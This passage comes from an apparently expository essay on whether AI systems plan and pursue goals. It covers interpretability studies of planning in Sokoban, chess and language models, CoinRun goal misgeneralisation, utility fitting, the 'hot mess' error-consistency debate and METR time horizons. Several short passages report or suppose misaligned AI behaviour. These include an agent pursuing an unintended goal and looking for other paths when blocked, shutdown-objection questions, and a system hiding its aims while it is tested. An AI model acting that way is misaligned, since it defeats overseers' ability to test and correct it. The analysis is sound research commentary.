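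The network in the orbit experiment could have failed the test on forces and still learned a compact, general rule. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, without Newton's law, and a network that had learned his ellipses could do the same. The changing formulas are better evidence of piecemeal rules. But these networks learned only to predict sequences, and none had to choose an action to bring about a distant result.

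### A puzzle-solving network that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure, but its network had a memory and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

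Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network started on an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Making the agent wait five steps before moving gave it 15 more rounds of computation, and the routes became more accurate.

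To test whether the routes affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the weights for "never" to the squares along the short path, and the weights for the correct direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random weights of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

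Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels. Their results show how far apart reading and driving can be:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score out of 100 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
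| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the agent's own direction predicted fairly well, but changing the activations it read rarely changed what the agent did. The plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes, which a probe could predict up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

This agent also often starts a level by walking in a circle back to where it began, which apparently gives the network more time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster while it circles than at other times. The circling looks sphexish, but an observer who counted it as a mistake would be making the same error that some of Fabre's successors may have made with the wasp.

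Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has separate sets of activations for each direction, laid out like the board, and a high value on a square represents pushing the box from that square in that direction. The network builds a route in four steps.

1. It marks a few squares beside each box and each target.
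2. It extends each mark one square at a time, preferring to go straight and turning when it has to.
3. Where a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. Where two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 sets of activations that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other sets. When the researchers strengthened the weights that extend the routes, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

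Whether this is planning in the full sense depends on how the network chooses between plans. In 2024 the team had found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the highest. The later work found that routes compete, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. So the network considers alternatives and rejects the ones that fail. Among the rest, a shorter route usually wins because it connects first, apparently without the network comparing the routes' values.

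Each step is also a simple local rule, as in the Othello network, but here the rules together construct a route in advance, check it for obstacles and use it to choose a move. Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as a small example of the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. It is a favourable example, with 1.29 million parameters (adjustable weights) and an internal layout that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

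### Chess without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on position evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and it played at around grandmaster level without a search program. The result seems to favour the reflex view, because the network processes the board once to produce its answer. However, the network might still work out future moves internally, even though the software around it does no search.

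Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a network of similar design and strength, the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. They ran it without the engine's usual search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each puzzle, the player has a single winning line: a first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

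If the network looks ahead, it should store something about the third move before it plays the first. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. When they patched the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average by enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Leaving aside the altered square and the one where the first move would land, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

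One part of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, seriously damaged the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe on the network could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

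Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead should help, and they followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. Ruoss's network is so similar that it may look ahead too, but this is a guess because no one has examined how it computes its moves.

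A network may find the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have output at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was the winning one, but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these cases. A probe could still predict the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, and the same connection still mattered. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced the winning move with a quiet, safe one.

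When the researchers weakened the late layers' response to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. Caution is presumably a good rule in most games, but here it overrode a correct calculation, much as habit overrode what the amphetamine-exposed rats had learned about their food. Predicting an AI system's behaviour therefore requires knowing when a planner inside it determines what it does, as well as whether it contains one.

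### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a rhyming couplet is a convenient test of whether they prepare for later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen recount an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began that line. When the researchers altered representations of this kind, the model changed the final word and the words leading up to it.

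Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it has a representation with two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce a later word, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning. In their simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

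In tests of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, those with fewer than 2 billion parameters always used "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably used "an" when it should. The larger models contained features, patterns of activity tied to a single concept, that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly used "a", multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely. The same changes had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models use by default.

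The models did less well on couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before the rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models had a target sound but didn't choose earlier words to lead up to it, and they usually handled the rhyme near the end of the line.

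Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the same question in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change did almost nothing, while patching the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it.

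*What's the plan?* (2026) finds planning more widespread, with evidence of it in 23 open models, some with only 1 billion parameters, on rhyming and question answering. The findings probably differ in part because some tests are stricter than others. Together, these results suggest that language models can plan a few words ahead, that larger models do it more, and that a model can often get the same result in a simpler way. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard for a network to learn, so networks learn it only when easier methods aren't enough.

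All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why newer ones might plan more. In pre-training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still continues from the correct "an" in the text, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. Reasoning models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, but they can also write out their plans in a chain of thought, which may reduce their need to plan silently. Experiments with couplets can't settle whether these models plan silently more than older ones do.

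### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing, in grid mazes. The model received each whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to narrow corridors. The model chose an optimal step 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest.

The researchers then rotated the mazes, reflected them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes did not make the mazes harder or significantly affect the model's performance. A model following a rule such as "when in doubt, go right" would have done worse on the reflected mazes, so this model was evidently responding to the goal's location.

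The model also tended to move toward keys it did not need, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. When it needed the key to open a door, it always succeeded, and 98.7 per cent of its steps were optimal. When there was no door, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs, but 75 per cent of its non-optimal steps were toward the key. In a third maze, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

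Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. That sounds like a habit, though a model might also collect a key in case it proved useful. Either way, the key had little effect when it was out of the way, since the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs.

The probes gave a blurred picture of what was going on inside. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could identify what was in each square with about 75 per cent accuracy. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at walls. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 60 per cent. Information about the next step went the other way:

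| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five steps | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Before the model reasoned, its activations held a rough map and a faint outline of the route, but afterwards they held mostly the next move. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong steps in the real maze would have been right in the maze the researchers decoded from its activations, so many errors may have come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is only suggestive, because an imprecise probe would produce some such matches by itself.

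The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban because the interventions mostly failed. Patching had an effect only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map and the route had no effect. The researchers can read a map and a plan inside the model, but they have not shown that the model uses either one to choose its steps. The plan it follows may instead be in its written reasoning, which it can refer back to.

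In a harder version, fog hid the parts of the maze the model had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model of late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models' written reasoning was mostly about the next step and rarely mentioned where they had already been. The researchers attribute the mistakes to a lack of training on similar problems, and someone who holds the reflex view would give the same explanation.

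### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its developers intended.

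People who expect strongly goal-directed AI cite the agent as a small example of what worries them. It jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but it was heading to the wrong place. Training had rewarded it for getting the coin. Because the coin was always at the end of the level, nothing in training could show that the agent had learned to pursue something else.

The same run also fits the reflex view. An agent following the rule "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would finish any of the training levels, and it would also run past a coin in the middle of a level. On this reading the agent has no goal, right or wrong, and like the wasp is following a routine that used to coincide with success.

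Moving the coin can't show whether the agent wants to reach the end of the level or only runs right, since it would run past the coin in either case. A better test would be a level where the route to the end starts by going left. An agent that wanted to reach the end could work out the detour, while one that only ran right would get stuck against the first wall. Failure would still be ambiguous, because an agent that had never needed to turn back might want to reach the end and not know how. The Sokoban method could help. If researchers found a representation of the end of the level, moved it, and saw the agent change course, they would have good evidence of a goal. If they found that the agent's jumps depended only on the few squares in front of it, the jumps would be a reflex.

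Whether a trained network stores rules or makes plans affects how badly it could go wrong. If developers block the path of an agent with a bad reflex, they can expect it to stop there, but an agent with a bad goal may look for another path.

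## Whether larger models behave more consistently

An agent that keeps looking for other ways to act is most worrying if it consistently pursues the same goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that larger language models' choices fit a utility function better. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, larger models' mistakes are no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less so. Both findings can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the two groups measured different things.

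### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. They tested 23 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

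A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the team treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has mean utility *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ², and likewise for *y*, the chance that the model picks *x* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that both variances are 0.5. If the kayak's mean utility is 0.5 higher than a parrot's, the model should pick the kayak 69 per cent of the time. If the gap is 2, it should pick the kayak 98 per cent of the time. The team found the means and variances that best fitted some of a model's answers, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

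The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference are cycles. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent, so a trader would rarely find a cycle to exploit for money.

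Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models use these utilities. The value larger models gave a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes. The value they gave a situation also more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to, but this effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open hypothetical questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is still well short of always.

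### How much the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between human lives. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, which was the most widely noticed result.

A critic who reran part of the experiment with the released code thought the question was ambiguous. One option might be that 600 Christians are saved from a terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are. Neither option mentions what happens to the other group. The critic added that the other group dies, and GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker:

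| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that mentions the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic suggested that the models had been judging which piece of news was better. Suppose a model compares the news that doctors saved someone from malaria in Nigeria with the same news from the United States. The American case is more unusual and could mean that malaria is spreading there. A model could rank that news lower without placing a lower value on American lives.

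The paper's lead author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. He accepted that the models do not have a single utility function, and said letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

Mazeika and colleagues had already tried rewording the questions by translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing them inside long software logs. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is compatible with the critic's result, because a correlation over many outcomes can stay high while the ratio between two of them changes severalfold, and none of these rewordings clarified what would happen to the people the model did not choose.

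The method also removes one kind of inconsistency before measuring the rest. When a model had no strong preference, it often picked the same letter, "A" or "B", after the two outcomes were swapped, and so chose a different outcome each time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average the two orders, which they show makes the fitted utilities predict better. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging means that a good fit describes a model's averaged answers, not each individual answer.

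Numerical judgements are a harder test of consistency. A model that values one offer at $50 and another at $30 should answer $20 when asked how much money would make up the difference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce such answers, and reports that it could not. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without assigning them consistent dollar values.

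### Preferences that do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for a prize they badly want, as people usually do. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, so these models had very consistent preferences.

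The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could produce better or worse entries and that the judges would detect the difference.

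| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| Promise a highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Call the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Urge the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Promise to fund something harmful, instead of no promise | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better than they normally did, but they did not do so for outcomes they had ranked highly. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, but an equally fictional sponsor who promised to fund something harmful did make their work worse, perhaps because developers had trained them not to help with such causes.

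Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will work to bring those outcomes about. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) supports this view. In that study, models chose actions with uncertain results, and preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions much better than the preferences the models stated. Watching a model act seems to be a better way to learn what it pursues than asking it to rank outcomes.

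### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes instead of preferences. If an AI system pursues the wrong goal, it should keep failing in the same direction. If it is what they call a "hot mess", its failures should point in no particular direction. To tell these apart, they put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

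Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

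Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and a model answers C in 27 attempts and B in 3. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The right answer is then (0, 1, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0). The squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The variance works out at 0.18, so the error-incoherence is 0.18/1.80, or 0.10. Other patterns of answers give very different scores:

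| Model's answers when B is right | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C nine times in ten, otherwise B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| B one time in ten, otherwise A, C or D equally often | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| B nine times in ten, otherwise C | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The model that is right nine times in ten has the highest score, well above one that guesses. RobertM made this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* with a more extreme example. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, even though it is hardly ever wrong, and RobertM saw no reason to think such a model could not pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0.

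The measure depends partly on how often errors occur, although Hägele and colleagues intended it to describe what errors look like, however rare they are. Suppose a system passes a test with probability *p*. Its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. On a single test, the score therefore rises from 0 to 0.4 when a system improves from never passing to passing 40 per cent of the time. Over many tests, the score depends on how the failures are spread. A system that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5.

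### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in the summer of 2025. The models answered MMLU questions and harder science questions from GPQA, repaired software in SWE-bench, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would object to being switched off. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, so asking it only once would have revealed very little.

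The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. This rise was not inevitable. Models reason longer on harder questions, and one commenter thought it obvious that these would produce more variance, but more mistakes also mean more total error. On a single pass-or-fail test, a lower pass rate reduces error-incoherence.

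To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Another critic pointed out that this pattern might come from the questions. A short argument may make only one or two of the four answers look plausible, while a long one can include enough considerations to defend any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers even if the model's reasoning stayed coherent. The experiment can't rule this out.

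Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself. Perhaps an unusually long attempt often means the model has already run into trouble, whereas a larger reasoning budget gives it more chances to detect a mistake and backtrack.

### What changes with size

Hägele and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed flat or rose, although the results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. The length of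 a model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

RobertM objected to how the original paper presented these results. On MMLU, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and treat the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

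The way the measure is calculated may explain part of the pattern. A small model may get a very hard question wrong in the same way every time, while a larger one sometimes gets it right. This improvement makes the larger model's errors on that question less consistent. On easy questions, a large model may have only a few persistent errors left. Some of these could be mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is always right.

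Hägele and colleagues saw the effect of size most clearly in networks they trained to copy a hand-written optimiser. These networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and each had to follow 2,048 steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. If the same is true of future AI systems, their failures will look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

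RobertM replied that the small networks missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they had the wrong goal, so their bias is little evidence about skilled systems with a different goal. A defender of the paper answered that the experiment is still some evidence about whether skill or the goal is learned first. That is fair, but the evidence is weak because the training data contained only one objective, so the networks had no opportunity to learn a different one.

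Averaging several attempts, called ensembling, reduces variance without affecting bias. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, as theory predicts. For the example model, which is right nine times in ten, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02. Its total error would fall from 0.20 to 0.04, and its error-incoherence from 0.90 to 0.50.

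Inconsistent errors are therefore easier to fix than consistent ones, except when a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. As developers use more computation on each task, the remaining errors may be mostly consistent ones.

### Three things called coherence

After the criticism, one of the paper's authors conceded that calling the measured property "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt point the same way. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

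People in this debate use "coherence" for at least three properties: having consistent preferences, making the same mistakes each time, and directing many actions toward one goal.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistent a model's preferences are, while Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent its errors are. The two studies also treat the same randomness in opposite ways. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* in seven attempts out of ten. In the first study, the fitted utility function would show a preference for *x*, and the spread of its bell curves would account for the other three answers. In the second, if *x* were the right answer to an exam question, those three answers would count as error, mostly variance. The same model could therefore score as highly coherent in one study and highly incoherent in the other.

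Keeping many actions directed at one goal is another kind of consistency. An agent repairing a program may try different approaches on different days, and so fail in different ways, while every action still serves the repair. Varied behaviour can even be part of pursuing a goal well. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best defence against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. A model could also rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and still lose track of the task halfway through a project.

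Everyday judgements of coherence mix these properties. Sohl-Dickstein had earlier asked a small group of people to rank 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But the coherence question covered both how well an entity fitted a single utility function and how far it avoided undermining itself. Someone with a job, a family and an allotment is poorly described by a single goal, even if none of these undermines the others. A commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of Google, which is probably less well coordinated than when it had ten employees, but can do far more.

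The argument that long tasks require goal-directed systems depends on a system keeping many actions directed at one end. Soares can accept that a model's rare mistakes are random, as long as it recovers from them. The further claim that capable systems will become utility maximisers also requires them to have consistent preferences and act on them. Mazeika and colleagues' results support the claim that models have consistent preferences, but Zhou and Ackerman found evidence that the models they tested don't act on them.

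The prediction that AI failures will be accidents rather than determined pursuit of a wrong goal requires errors to be inconsistent and to remain common or serious. A defender of the paper argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail the same way every time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. This argument is reasonable for the failures Hägele and colleagues observed, but it is less reassuring about a system that hides its aims, because such a system could answer exam questions correctly, with an occasional random slip, for as long as anyone was testing it.

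The reflex view can be true without either kind of inconsistency, as the thermostat shows, but only if systems stop working toward an end when circumstances become unfamiliar. The view that agency can remain partial requires systems that consistently pursue one end within a task but have no preferences that govern everything else they do. Zhou and Ackerman's models are a modest example, because they worked harder when a prompt urged them to but did not work harder for the outcomes they had ranked highest.

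## How hard it has been to build AI agents that finish long tasks

Sticking to one goal during a task is useful only if the agent finishes the task, and the first popular language model agents rarely did. In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report, and the model could search the web, run code, write files and retrieve its earlier notes.

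AutoGPT had most of the parts of a modern agent, but it usually failed. Users watched it repeat the same search, divide subtasks into further subtasks, or redo work it had finished. The failures also cost money. Han Xiao, founder of the software company Jina AI, estimated in April 2023 that a step cost about 29 cents if it filled GPT-4's context window, the most text the model could process at once. At that price, a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40.

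AutoGPT is evidence that a capable model needs more than a goal and a loop to become an effective agent. GPT-4, the model it used, could write a sensible plan for a market study. But while its pre-training included many descriptions of people carrying out plans, it gave the model no practice at carrying out its own and dealing with the results.

### What developers added

The most important addition was reinforcement learning on whole tasks. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the score

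reward for this attempt − average reward for all the attempts.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to repair a program and two pass the tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each passing attempt a score of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Developers then adjust the weights to make the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

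This calculation doesn't identify which actions helped, so if a successful attempt included a pointless detour, training makes the model more likely to repeat the detour too. But over thousands of tasks, useful actions appear more often in successful attempts, so the model gets better at things like rerunning the tests after an edit. The model learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, because they all score 0. Developers therefore have to supply many tasks that the model can do only sometimes, each with a reliable way to check the result.

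Developers also had to improve the tools that agents use. SWE-agent, a scaffold that researchers at Princeton University released in 2024, gave GPT-4 a simplified set of commands for searching and editing code. With it, GPT-4 fixed 12.5 per cent of the software faults in SWE-bench, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best earlier system that couldn't interact with the code. Later scaffolds keep notes and to-do lists in files, summarise old text when the context window fills up, and prompt the model to check its work before it stops.

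Making models bigger was no substitute for this training. In a comparison of three open models on file, spreadsheet and database tasks, a model with 400 billion parameters did only slightly better on some tasks than one with 32 billion. Reinforcement learning was the main reason the most reliable of the three did better.

Developers publish little about what this work costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training its R1 reasoning model cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. But R1 was trained mostly on problems it could answer in a single response, and long tasks with tools take more computing per attempt. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. Neither company's account includes the cost of the people who write the tasks and the checks.

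### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form to the results:

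P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

If *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 0.86, the agent should succeed on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, but its success rate should reach 99 per cent only for tasks of about three minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

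A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault. Soares expected this sort of work to require wanting in the behaviourist sense.

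Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and progress then sped up. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

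| Model | METR's result published | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year and the same rate Faisal reports. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, had estimated the same rate and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Progress had not slowed by November 2026.

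The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a large systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

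Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive, because it happened in the harder range.

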